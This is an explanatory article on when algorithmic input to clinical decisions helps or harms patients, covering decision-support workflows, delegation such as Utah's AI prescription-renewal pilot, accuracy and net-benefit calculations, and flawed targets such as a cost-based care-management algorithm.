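# When algorithmic input to clinical decisions helps or harms, and how to specify what is delegated

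## How algorithms enter clinical decisions

Algorithmic input is any score, alert, classification, recommendation or drafted plan that a computer contributes to a decision about a patient. It ranges from simple rules, such as a warning that two drugs interact, to machine-learning models that read scans and language models that write clinic notes. Usually the algorithm advises and a clinician decides. This is called decision support. Sometimes a hospital, a screening programme or a regulator deliberately lets the algorithm's output stand as the decision for a defined set of cases. This is called delegation.

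The same kind of tool can work well in one setting and badly in another. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that advice sometimes improved clinicians' decisions and sometimes did not, often for no clear reason. Experienced clinicians may gain less than beginners, though the studies disagree on this. Explaining the advice can increase trust in it, even when it is wrong.

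The number of medical devices containing artificial intelligence (AI) is growing quickly. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of these devices. The FDA granted 335 of them in 2025, compared with 18 in 2016, and about three-quarters of the total are in radiology. These authorisations are permissions to sell, so they show little about how often anyone uses the devices.

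### Forms of algorithmic input

The main forms, with a clinical example of each, are these:

- A risk score puts a number on a future event, such as an inpatient's chance of returning to hospital within a month.
- An alert draws attention to a patient or an order. Some record systems warn staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt them to start treatment.
- A classification places a scan or signal in a category, for instance a head scan with or without bleeding inside the skull.
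- A measurement replaces manual work, as when software sizes the chambers of the heart on an ultrasound.
- A recommendation proposes an action, such as a dose of insulin.
- A draft gives the clinician something to edit, such as discharge instructions or a radiotherapy plan.
- A default fills in part of an order in advance, such as the number of tablets.
- An executed decision needs no clinician at the time, as when software renews a prescription and sends it to the pharmacy.

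The devices that regulators list differ from the tools that doctors report using. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe, 2026) sorts 1,357 FDA listings by function. Of these, 57.5% interpret images or signals, 28.0% produce predictions, alerts or risk scores, 7.7% help to plan treatment, and only 1.1% handle documentation and other workflow tasks. Yet text tools were the most commonly reported in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, conducted early that year. Among the US physicians who responded, 39% said they used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 30% to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 17% to assist with diagnosis.

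US law explains part of the gap. A 2016 act removed certain decision support from the legal definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. A hospital that wants to know where algorithms affect its patients' care therefore has to make its own inventory. It may still overlook some algorithms, because about a quarter of the entries Alshahrani counted are for scanners and other imaging systems, whose users may not notice the AI inside.

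### Unnoticed influence and deliberate delegation

An algorithm can change a decision without anyone having chosen to let it, and the clearest evidence comes from defaults. At a Michigan hospital, researchers lowered the preset number of opioid doses after tonsil surgery from 30 to 12 and deliberately told nobody. The share of prescriptions for exactly 12 doses rose by 45.3 percentage points compared with a control group. *Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* (Chua, Thorne and colleagues, 2023) reports follow-up interviews with 16 of the surgeons. None remembered noticing the change, although ten had written at least one 12-dose prescription, and several of those ten believed the default had not affected them. The interviews took place a year after the change, so some surgeons may have noticed it and forgotten.

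Patients seem to have done well with this default. The original evaluation, *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, found no change in pain control or pain-related visits, though sleep appeared to worsen somewhat. But a badly chosen default would have influenced prescribing just as much.

The effect of changing a default varies widely. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, a randomised trial at 36 primary care and emergency sites, found that a default of 10 tablets raised the share of prescriptions for 10 or fewer by only 7.6 percentage points. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* reports a much larger effect at a hospital that wanted more platelet counts after transfusions. Staff ordered the test for 7% of patients before the default changed,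 59.4% afterwards, and 7.5% once the hospital switched it back. This reversal makes it hard to attribute the increase to anything other than the default.

A reordered worklist can be just as invisible. Software moves some scans to the top of the queue, and the radiologist opens whatever comes next. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* (Agarwal, Wood and colleagues, 2023) covers one study in which the radiologists did not know that software had changed the order. When software offers a first suggestion, the clinician sees it but may not notice how far it has narrowed the diagnoses she goes on to consider. She may also not notice her own automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output despite evidence against it.

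Delegation requires a decision by someone with the authority to make it, and a definition of the cases it covers. The AMA's billing rules help show where advice ends. Under *CPT Appendix S*, which an editorial panel revised in May 2026, software is assistive if it presents relevant data without deriving a score or category, augmentative if it derives one, and autonomous if it also reaches a clinical interpretation by itself. The autonomous class has three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a doctor must accept or reject it. At Level II, an action is pending and the doctor has a reasonable opportunity to stop it. At Level III, the software starts the action, which continues unless a doctor intervenes.

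The label "autonomous" therefore covers both decision support and delegation. Level I is decision support, since nothing happens until a doctor agrees. At Levels II and III, the output takes effect if the doctor does nothing. A hospital can also move from decision support to delegation unintentionally. If busy staff accept nearly every default, what is officially decision support becomes close to delegation in practice, but without written criteria for which cases it should cover.

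### Four workflows

An algorithm's effects can depend on when its output arrives. Breast screening offers good examples, because many programmes already have two clinicians, called readers, examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

An algorithm can serve as a check after the clinician has reached a view without seeing its output. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which two readers examined every mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the software's output. If they decided against recall but the software had flagged the mammogram, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious regions marked. Software used this way can only add recalls, so its mistakes lead to extra reading and needless follow-up but cannot cancel the recall of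 a patient whose cancer the readers have already found.

Screening programmes can also use a second opinion from software to save labour. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening*, a retrospective study of 306,839 mammograms, tested a design in which a second human read a case only when the software's result differed from the first reader's. This changes the risk, because no second person checks the mammogram when the first reader and the software both miss a cancer.

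When clinician and software work at the same time, the output is on the screen as the clinician works. Two of the studies in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to combine software with readers, offered radiologists heat maps and scores on demand during the ordinary read and left the decision to them. This arrangement adds no step, but it leaves no record of what the radiologist would have thought alone. Notes drafted by software have a similar weakness, since the clinician starts from the software's version. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, warn of passive checking and of hidden work in verifying drafts. They favour designs that let clinicians reason independently before they see a recommendation.

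An algorithm used as a *sorter* decides the order in which clinicians see cases, or how much attention each case gets. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports a review by Momin and colleagues of 38 studies of radiology worklists. Software that reordered the list, leaving the radiologist less to decide, cut turnaround time by 43.7%, while software that only displayed a notice cut it by 7.6%. Because sorting doesn't add radiologists, moving one scan up the queue makes others wait longer, and a sick patient whose scan the software wrongly rates as low-risk may wait longest.

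When the *algorithm acts alone*, no clinician looks at the case before the output takes effect. In some of the designs in the same breast-screening review, software declared the lowest-risk mammograms normal, which removed between 20% and 70% of examinations from the human workload. In others, it also recalled the highest-risk women automatically. These designs use software to sort most cases for human readers, but delegate the decision to it at one or both ends of the risk scale.

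In Utah's prescription pilot with the company Doctronic, software goes beyond reading an image and issues a treatment. A patient with a chronic condition picks from earlier prescriptions and answers clinical questions, and if the software finds a refill appropriate, it sends the order straight to a pharmacy, according to Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, after which the software handles that class by itself. It passes uncertain cases to a doctor, which is called deferral. State and federal law would not normally permit this. Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled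 that it does not plan to intervene, as the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July.

Doctronic told the state that its system had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. This is at best indirect evidence about renewing long-term medicines, because urgent care is a different task and matching a doctor's plan does not establish that the patient did well.

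### What counts as harm

Algorithmic input does harm when it leaves patients worse off than they would have been without it. Software that often makes mistakes may still help where the alternative is a long wait or no specialist at all, and very accurate software may do harm if it replaces someone better. In Utah, the alternative to an automatic prescription renewal might be a careful review by a doctor for one patient and a month without tablets for another, so the balance of harm and benefit could differ between them even if the software treated them identically.

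Six kinds of harm recur, including wrong treatment, missed treatment and delay. Patients get the wrong treatment when someone acts on a false result, or when software renews a drug that now interacts with another. They miss treatment they need when a result is falsely reassuring, such as when a screening program clears a mammogram that contains a cancer. They wait longer when sorting software moves them down the list.

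False alarms lead to excess testing. In *False Positives in Artificial Intelligence Prioritization Software for Intracranial Hemorrhage Identification*, Cardoso, Adly and colleagues (2023) describe two patients in whom the software falsely reported fresh bleeding on head scans taken after surgery. They urge closer review of such flags to spare patients unnecessary scans and worry. Two cases are too few to show how common the problem is, but they identify patients scanned after surgery as a group in whom to look for it.

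Unequal care arises when an algorithm works less well for some groups than for others, which good average performance can hide. Loss of clinical skill is the slowest harm to appear and the hardest to attribute. In the AMA survey, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about it, with 70% somewhat or very concerned about students and residents and 28% about themselves. The survey recorded only opinions, and Strong and colleagues found that few studies in their review raised the subject and none had tested it systematically over time.

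The same review shows that researchers rarely measure harm in the sense used here. Of the 140 studies, 121 reported positive findings, but mostly on accuracy, speed or acceptance. Even among the 26 studies on treatment, only four measured effectiveness by patient outcomes.

### Accuracy measures on 1,000 patients

Most published evidence consists of accuracy figures, and a small table is enough to explain them. Agarwal and colleagues pooled studies of software that detects bleeding on head scans and arrived at a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each. From recent UK practice they took 10% as a realistic share of scans with bleeding. Applied to 1,000 patients, those figures give:

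| | Bleeding | No bleeding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Software does not flag it | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged, here 810 of 900, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 90 of 180, or 50%. Half of all flags are therefore false alarms, even though sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

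Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If only 10 patients in 1,000 had bleeding, the same software would flag 9 of them along with 99 patients without bleeding, and about one flag in twelve would be right. A product's flags can therefore be right more often in testing than in practice if the condition is more common in the test data. In one evaluation that Agarwal and colleagues reviewed, 42% of the scans showed bleeding and 70% of the flags were correct. They calculated that only 27% of the flags would be correct at a prevalence of 10%.

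Developers can also change the threshold at which the software raises a flag. The product in that evaluation had a second setting that found 82% of the bleeds instead of 95%, but 47% of its flags would be correct at the same 10% prevalence. Which setting is better depends on how harmful a missed bleed is compared with a false alarm, which the table doesn't measure.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose the software shows a 50% probability of bleeding beside each of the 180 flagged scans and 1% beside each of the others. Bleeding is present in half of the flagged scans and in 10 of the other 820, so the software is well calibrated. If it showed 90% beside every flagged scan, its sensitivity and specificity would be the same, but a doctor who believed the number would be far too confident. Even a perfectly calibrated program can be useless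 for telling patients apart, as it would be if it gave all 1,000 a 10% probability.

### The order of checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work. A calculation on paper can show whether the algorithm's advice is likely to raise or lower the number of right decisions, given how often the algorithm is right and how clinicians respond to right and wrong advice. The next check is whether the algorithm learned to predict the right quantity, because a precise estimate of the wrong one doesn't help a patient. If the tool passes both checks, the clinic can measure its accuracy on local patients, observe how local clinicians respond to it, and compare patients' outcomes with and without it.

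Delegation comes after that, since it removes the clinician who might have caught an error. The people in charge have to decide whether to delegate, write the rules that route each case, and settle who is responsible for the result and what patients should know. They can then reduce human review in stages, with monitoring and an agreed stopping point.

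## Calculating whether advice helps or harms

When the algorithm and the clinician agree on a yes-or-no decision, the advice gives her no reason to change her mind, so any effect on accuracy should come from the cases where they would disagree. Let B be the share of all cases in which the algorithm is right and the clinician alone would be wrong, and let C be the share in which the algorithm is wrong and the clinician alone would be right. Advice could raise her accuracy by at most B and lower it by at most C.

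How much of each happens depends on how she responds. The correction rate, c, is the share of B cases in which right advice changes her decision. The misleading rate, m, is the share of C cases in which wrong advice changes it. Advice therefore adds cB right decisions and removes mC:

**change in accuracy = cB − mC**

Suppose the clinician alone is right in 80% of cases, the algorithm is right in 90%, and their errors are independent, so the algorithm is wrong equally often on the cases she gets right and the cases she gets wrong. Then B is 0.90 × 0.20, or 18%, and C is 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%. If c and m are both 0.5, advice corrects 9% of her decisions and makes 4% wrong, so her accuracy rises by 5 points to 85%. If the algorithm is right in only 70% of cases, B is 14% and C is 24%. Advice then corrects 7% of her decisions and makes 12% wrong, so her accuracy falls by 5 points to 75%.

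*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines the same two rates under other names. It calls c "relative AI reliance" and 1 − m "relative self-reliance". Both exclude cases where the person and the software agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice. Many studies instead report how often people's final answers match correct advice, which can be high even if the advice never changed a decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies and finds that researchers still measure reliance in several incompatible ways, so it helps to check how a study defines its rate before using it as c or m.

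*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) provides data for testing the formula. Endoscopists looked for early cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet, with and without software. In 1,034 assessments, the software was right and the unaided endoscopist wrong 240 times, and the reverse happened 70 times. Endoscopists corrected 86 of the 240 wrong answers when given right advice and abandoned 20 of the 70 right answers when given wrong advice, so the predicted gain is 66 right decisions, or 6.4 percentage points. The actual gain was 60, or 5.8 points, because endoscopists also changed their answer in 16 assessments where the software had agreed with them, 11 times for the worse and 5 times for the better.

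### How much the overlap of errors matters

B − C equals the algorithm's accuracy minus the clinician's, because the cases that both get right count equally towards each accuracy. When c and m are equal, the change is c(B − C), or c times the difference in accuracy. For given accuracies, the overlap between their errors doesn't affect this change. If the algorithm and the clinician share fewer errors, B and C grow by the same amount, so the extra corrections and extra spoiled decisions cancel out.

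Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) prove a special case in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* If two parties settle every disagreement by tossing a coin, their joint accuracy is the average of their separate accuracies, whatever the correlation between their errors. A coin toss corresponds to c = m = 0.5, so parties with accuracies of 80% and 90% have a joint accuracy of 85%.

When c and m differ, the change equals c times the difference in accuracy, plus (c − m)C. The effect of overlap then depends on whether c or m is higher. The table keeps the clinician's accuracy at 80% and the algorithm's at 90%, and shows the change in percentage points.

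| How their errors overlap | B | C | c = 0.5, m = 0.5 | c = 0.6, m = 0.3 | c = 0.3, m = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm errs only where the clinician also errs | 10% | 0% | +5 | +6 | +3 |
| Independent errors | 18% | 8% | +5 | +8.4 | +0.6 |
| They are never both wrong | 20% | 10% | +5 | +9 | 0 |

Researchers often recommend pairing people with software that makes different mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found smaller gains from advice on a task where the software's errors more closely matched people's. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, likewise say the gains are largest in uncertain tasks where the two kinds of error can offset each other. The recommendation is good for a clinician who can often tell right output from wrong, but the last column shows that different mistakes make things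 worse for one who is misled more easily than she is corrected.

A clinic can count B and C directly if clinicians first judge a sample of cases without the algorithm. If it knows only the two error rates, e₁ and e₂, and the correlation between the errors, r, it can use a formula from Guo and colleagues to calculate the share of cases that both get wrong: e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)). With error rates of 20% and 10% and a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong in 5.6% of cases. Subtracting this from each error rate gives a B of 14.4% and a C of 4.4%. The paper also gives a simple cut-off for the correlation above which the two together cannot outperform the better one alone, but it is exact only when both are barely better than chance, so it is a poor guide for most clinical work.

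### How accurate the algorithm has to be

Advice helps when cB is larger than mC. If the clinician's and the algorithm's errors are independent, this means the algorithm's odds of being right must exceed the clinician's odds multiplied by m/c. A clinician who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. If wrong advice sways her one and a half times as often as right advice does (m = 1.5c), the algorithm needs odds better than 6 to 1, or an accuracy above about 86%. An algorithm that is right 84% of the time would lower her accuracy, even though it is more accurate than she is.

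If wrong advice instead sways her only half as often as right advice, odds of 2 to 1 are enough, and an algorithm with 70% accuracy would help her a little. Schemmer and colleagues saw something similar outside medicine when they asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews. They chose the reviews so that the software was right only half the time. In the group that saw only the software's verdict, c and m were almost equal at about 0.29. These people were right 55.5% of the time on their own, so the formula predicts a loss of 1.6 points, and they lost 1.56. For the other group, the software also highlighted the words behind its verdict. In that group, c was 0.39, m was 0.31, and accuracy rose by 2.45 points. If errors were independent, the formula would predict a gain of under 1 point for this group, so it correctly predicts an improvement but underestimates its size.

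### When the pair beats the algorithm alone

A hospital that will keep a clinician in charge of every case needs to know whether advice makes her better than she was. If it is considering delegation, it also needs to know whether she adds anything to the algorithm. Compared with the algorithm acting alone, the pair gains the C cases in which she rejects wrong advice, and loses the B cases in which she rejects right advice. The pair is therefore more accurate when:

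**(1 − m)C > (1 − c)B**

In the first example, with the algorithm at 90% and c = m = 0.5, the left side is 4% and the right side is 9%. Advice raises the clinician from 80% to 85%, but the algorithm alone would have reached 90%. If c were 0.7 and m were 0.2, the left side would be 6.4% and the right side 5.4%, and the clinician and algorithm together would reach 91%.

The clinician and algorithm together can be more accurate than either alone only if c is greater than m. When the two rates are equal, their joint accuracy lies between their individual accuracies. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, reach a matching result for clinicians who see the advice from the start. If these clinicians can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones, their expected accuracy never exceeds the algorithm's.

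The same paper gives a quick test that requires no unaided decisions. An algorithm with 90% accuracy is wrong in 10 cases out of 100. If the clinician overrides it in more than 20, at least 11 of those overrides must be mistakes and at most 10 can be corrections, so she is less accurate than the algorithm alone. For an algorithm with 70% accuracy, the limit is 60 overrides. A clinician who stays under the limit may be improving on the algorithm, but this test can't confirm it.

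In the Barrett's study, endoscopists rejected wrong advice and stayed right 50 times, but rejected right advice and stayed wrong 154 times. They were right in 74.5% of assessments with the software's help, while the software alone was right in 85.1%. A meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited by Guo and colleagues, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) showed 504 videos of bowel lesions to 21 endoscopists, who did better with the software than either did alone. They followed its advice more readily when it was right than when it was wrong.

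A pair's accuracy can be at most the algorithm's accuracy plus C, which would require the clinician to accept all the right advice and none of the wrong. Actual accuracy can be far lower. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people recruited online with language models on 3,957 questions about factual claims, reasoning and the behaviour of AI systems. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of questions and one of the models on 65.3%, but at least one of the two was right on 78.0%. When people saw the model's candidate answers, they did worse on the questions it had got wrong, which are the only ones where they could have improved on it.

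### When one error is worse than another

So far, all errors have counted the same. A missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy, however, and advice can reduce one while increasing the other. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 to take this into account. It starts from the threshold probability, pₜ, which is the risk of disease at which a doctor and patient would choose to act. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* gives the formula:

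**net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pₜ/(1 − pₜ)**

TP is the number of patients chosen for action who have the disease, FP is the number chosen who don't, and n is the total number of patients. The threshold reflects how harmful a missed case is compared with an unnecessary action. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example in which missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure, so the threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. Among five patients who each have a 20% risk, one on average has cancer. Treating none of them misses one cancer, and treating all of them causes four unnecessary procedures, so the two choices do equal harm. Each false positive therefore counts a quarter as much as a true positive.

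Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have cancer. Advice raises the clinician's accuracy by the same 5 points as before:

| Per 1,000 patients | Clinician alone | Clinician with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers sent for biopsy | 80 | 60 |
| Unnecessary biopsies | 180 | 110 |
| Right decisions | 800 | 850 |
| Net benefit at a 20% threshold | 0.0350 | 0.0325 |

Advice prevents 70 unnecessary biopsies but leads to 20 more missed cancers, so 50 more decisions are right. At this threshold, avoiding 70 unnecessary biopsies counts as much as finding 17.5 cancers. Net benefit therefore falls by 0.0025, which is equivalent to finding 2.5 fewer cancers per 1,000 patients with no change in unnecessary biopsies.

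Accounting for the relative harm of false negatives and false positives requires calculating cB − mC separately for patients with and without the disease, still as shares of all patients. The change in net benefit is the result for patients with the disease plus pₜ/(1 − pₜ) times the result for those without it. The rates c and m may differ between the groups, for instance if a clinician finds it easier to drop a suspicion than to raise one. At a threshold pₜ of 50%, both errors have equal weight, so the change in net benefit equals the change in accuracy.

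Whether advice helps or harms can depend on the threshold. In the example, advice is worth having only if a missed cancer is less than 3.5 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, which corresponds to a threshold above about 22%. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a threshold of 5% means untreated disease is 19 times worse than unnecessary treatment. At that threshold, the loss from advice grows to the equivalent of about 16 cancers per 1,000 patients, and the clinician with advice does barely better than sending everyone for biopsy.

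Nobody can measure the ratio of harms exactly, and *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that patients and clinicians may have different thresholds. Analysts therefore usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which concerns screening for opioid misuse, uses thresholds from 5% to 50% and compares each tool with treating everyone and treating no one. When evaluating advice to a clinician, the plot should also include the clinician working alone, because that is the care patients would otherwise get. If the curves cross within the range that patients and doctors consider reasonable, the clinic has to decide how bad each kind of error is before it can say whether the advice helps.

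### Averages that hide a loss

Suppose advice raises accuracy by 5 percentage points for 90% of patients and lowers it by 15 points for the other 10%. The average change is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 15, or +3 points. Among 1,000 patients, the larger group gets 45 more correct decisions and the smaller group gets 15 fewer. Readers who see only the average would conclude that the advice helps modestly and miss the harm to the smaller group.

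This pattern can arise in ordinary conditions. Suppose a clinician is right 80% of the time in both groups, with c = m = 0.5, and an algorithm is right 90% of the time in the large group and 50% in the small one. The algorithm's overall accuracy is 86%, higher than hers, but its advice changes her accuracy by exactly +5 points in the large group and −15 in the small one. The small group could be patients scanned soon after surgery, or people whose skin colour was rare in the training images. If the clinic could identify these patients in advance and switch the advice off for them, the average gain would rise from 3 points to 4.5 and neither group would lose accuracy.

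Finding such a group takes a deliberate search. A trial with 200 patients would include about 20 from the small group. A loss of 15 percentage points among them would amount to three decisions, which could easily be chance. It is therefore better to name the groups that might do badly before the study starts, recruit enough patients from each, and calculate cB − mC for each group separately.

Shi and colleagues report a case outside medicine in which one form of help barely changed people's overall accuracy, which fell from 62.5% to 61.7%. But accuracy rose by more than 30 points on a set of questions about bias and fell by 26.3 points on a set about factual claims.

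Averages over clinicians can hide losses too. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that dermatologists gained 1 point on average from advice, but individual results ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 17. Each dermatologist judged only 24 cases, so a loss of 8 points is two cases, and some of this spread is probably luck. A clinic would need many more cases from a doctor before concluding that advice harms that doctor's work.

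### What the calculation leaves out

Clinicians sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to the advice. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, had 13 doctors diagnose 100 ear images, first on their own and then with software three months later. Forty-six right diagnoses became wrong, but in 33 of these the doctor's original diagnosis matched the software's. The researchers attributed those 33 to ordinary variation between readings. Attributing all 46 to bad advice would greatly exaggerate the harm, and some of the apparent corrections may also be ordinary variation. A comparison group that reads the cases twice without advice would show how much to subtract.

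Many clinical decisions also have more than two possible answers. Two parties can then both be wrong and still disagree. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a pair may also settle on an answer that neither first proposed. This happened 14 times in the ear study. Such cases fall outside both B and C, so the formula needs extra terms for them. It is simpler to reduce the question to one yes-or-no decision, such as whether to refer the patient.

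The two rates can change for the same clinician. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people rely too much on very accurate software and too little on weaker software. A better version of an algorithm may therefore raise m along with B, and a forecast that uses the old rates would be too optimistic. The rates can also change from one case to the next, since Jackson and colleagues found studies in which wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in the software and their confidence in their own decisions. Clinicians who commit to an answer before seeing the output may stick to it, so rates measured that way may not apply where the output is on the screen from the start.

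Finally, the calculation covers only whether decisions are right. It leaves out the time spent reading advice, how long other patients wait as a result, and whether the treatment that followed a right decision worked. Advice with no effect on accuracy could still be worth having if it let a clinic see patients sooner. If the extra diagnoses were of disease that would never have caused symptoms, a 5-point gain in accuracy could be worth little.

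## Checking what the algorithm was built to achieve

The formula cB − mC assumes that everyone agrees on which decisions are right, but the developer may have had a different standard. An algorithm's target variable is the quantity it was trained to predict, and developers usually measure its accuracy against that quantity. If the target differs from what the clinician needs to know, the algorithm can be very accurate and still mislead her.

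Software that recommends treatment can have the same fault. A program that rated treatments for Parkinson's disease only by how well patients move might recommend doses of dopamine drugs high enough to cause compulsive gambling, and still do well by that measure.

A hospital can look for this problem before it collects any data of its own:

1. Name the clinical question, including the action that depends on the answer. "Which patients are high-risk?" is too vague. "Which patients would stay out of hospital if a nurse phoned them every week?" is precise enough to compare with a target.
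2. Name the target variable. The developer should be able to state what it counted, in which patients and over what period. For a prompt that nobody trained on data, ask what makes it appear and what result its designers counted as success.
3. Ask who chose the target and why. Convenience is a common reason, since billing records are plentiful and good measures of health are not.
4. Ask who gains from the output, and whether they would gain more if it came out higher or lower.

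A target that differs from the clinical question may still be a good guide for most patients. To find those it fails, reviewers can take patients with the same score and compare them on a measure closer to what the clinician wants to know.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to help choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms, which *Iatrogenic to AI-trogenic Harm* (de Kok) identifies as an Optum product. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile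 of risk for its programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

The hospital wanted to know who needed extra care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and did so about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

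Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will therefore tend to rate a Black patient below an equally sick White patient, and this one did so even though race was not among its inputs. When the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

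Cost was a reasonable target to try, because the programmes exist partly to save money and sicker people cost more on average. To see how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way, each on a different target. The table shows how much of each outcome the 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for, and how many of those patients were Black.

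| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients is nearly twice as high in the last row as in the first, even though the three algorithms differ by less than 5 percentage points on each outcome. A buyer who compared only their predictive performance might therefore think the choice between them unimportant.

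Doctors did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have made it 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the doctors' judgement. Still, they give little reason to expect that a clinician's review will make up for a badly chosen target.

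The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They didn't need new input data or a new training method.

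They hoped to build the improvement into a later version of the product. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators asked UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, to stop using the algorithm unless the company could show that it did not discriminate. De Kok criticises Optum for emphasising future improvements in its first responses instead of acknowledging the harm already done. The 84% figure comes from a test on existing records, so it doesn't establish how many hospitals later changed their algorithm or whether more of the sickest patients got a place.

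The programme should go to the patients who would benefit most from it, and even a good measure of illness is only a proxy for that benefit. Hospitals assume that patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, but some very sick patients may gain little from extra appointments, while a less sick patient might avoid a hospital stay because of them. To predict benefit directly, a developer would need to know how similar patients fare with and without the programme.

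### Prompts that a drug company paid for

The cost algorithm appears to have caused harm by accident, but in the Practice Fusion case, a drug manufacturer paid to influence what doctors saw. Practice Fusion supplied electronic health records to doctors' offices across the United States. In January 2020, the US Department of Justice announced that Practice Fusion would pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. The company admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer, which had paid it nearly $1 million for prompts intended to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids. The manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty later that year to charges that covered these payments.

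According to the Department of Justice, drug companies helped Practice Fusion select the guidelines behind its prompts and decide which patients would trigger them, and in some cases drafted the wording. Testing whether such a prompt appears for the right patients would not reveal this influence, because the test would count the patients its sponsor had chosen as the right ones. Asking who gains from the output would at least raise suspicion. A hospital can also require suppliers to disclose in the contract any payment from a company whose products the software might recommend.

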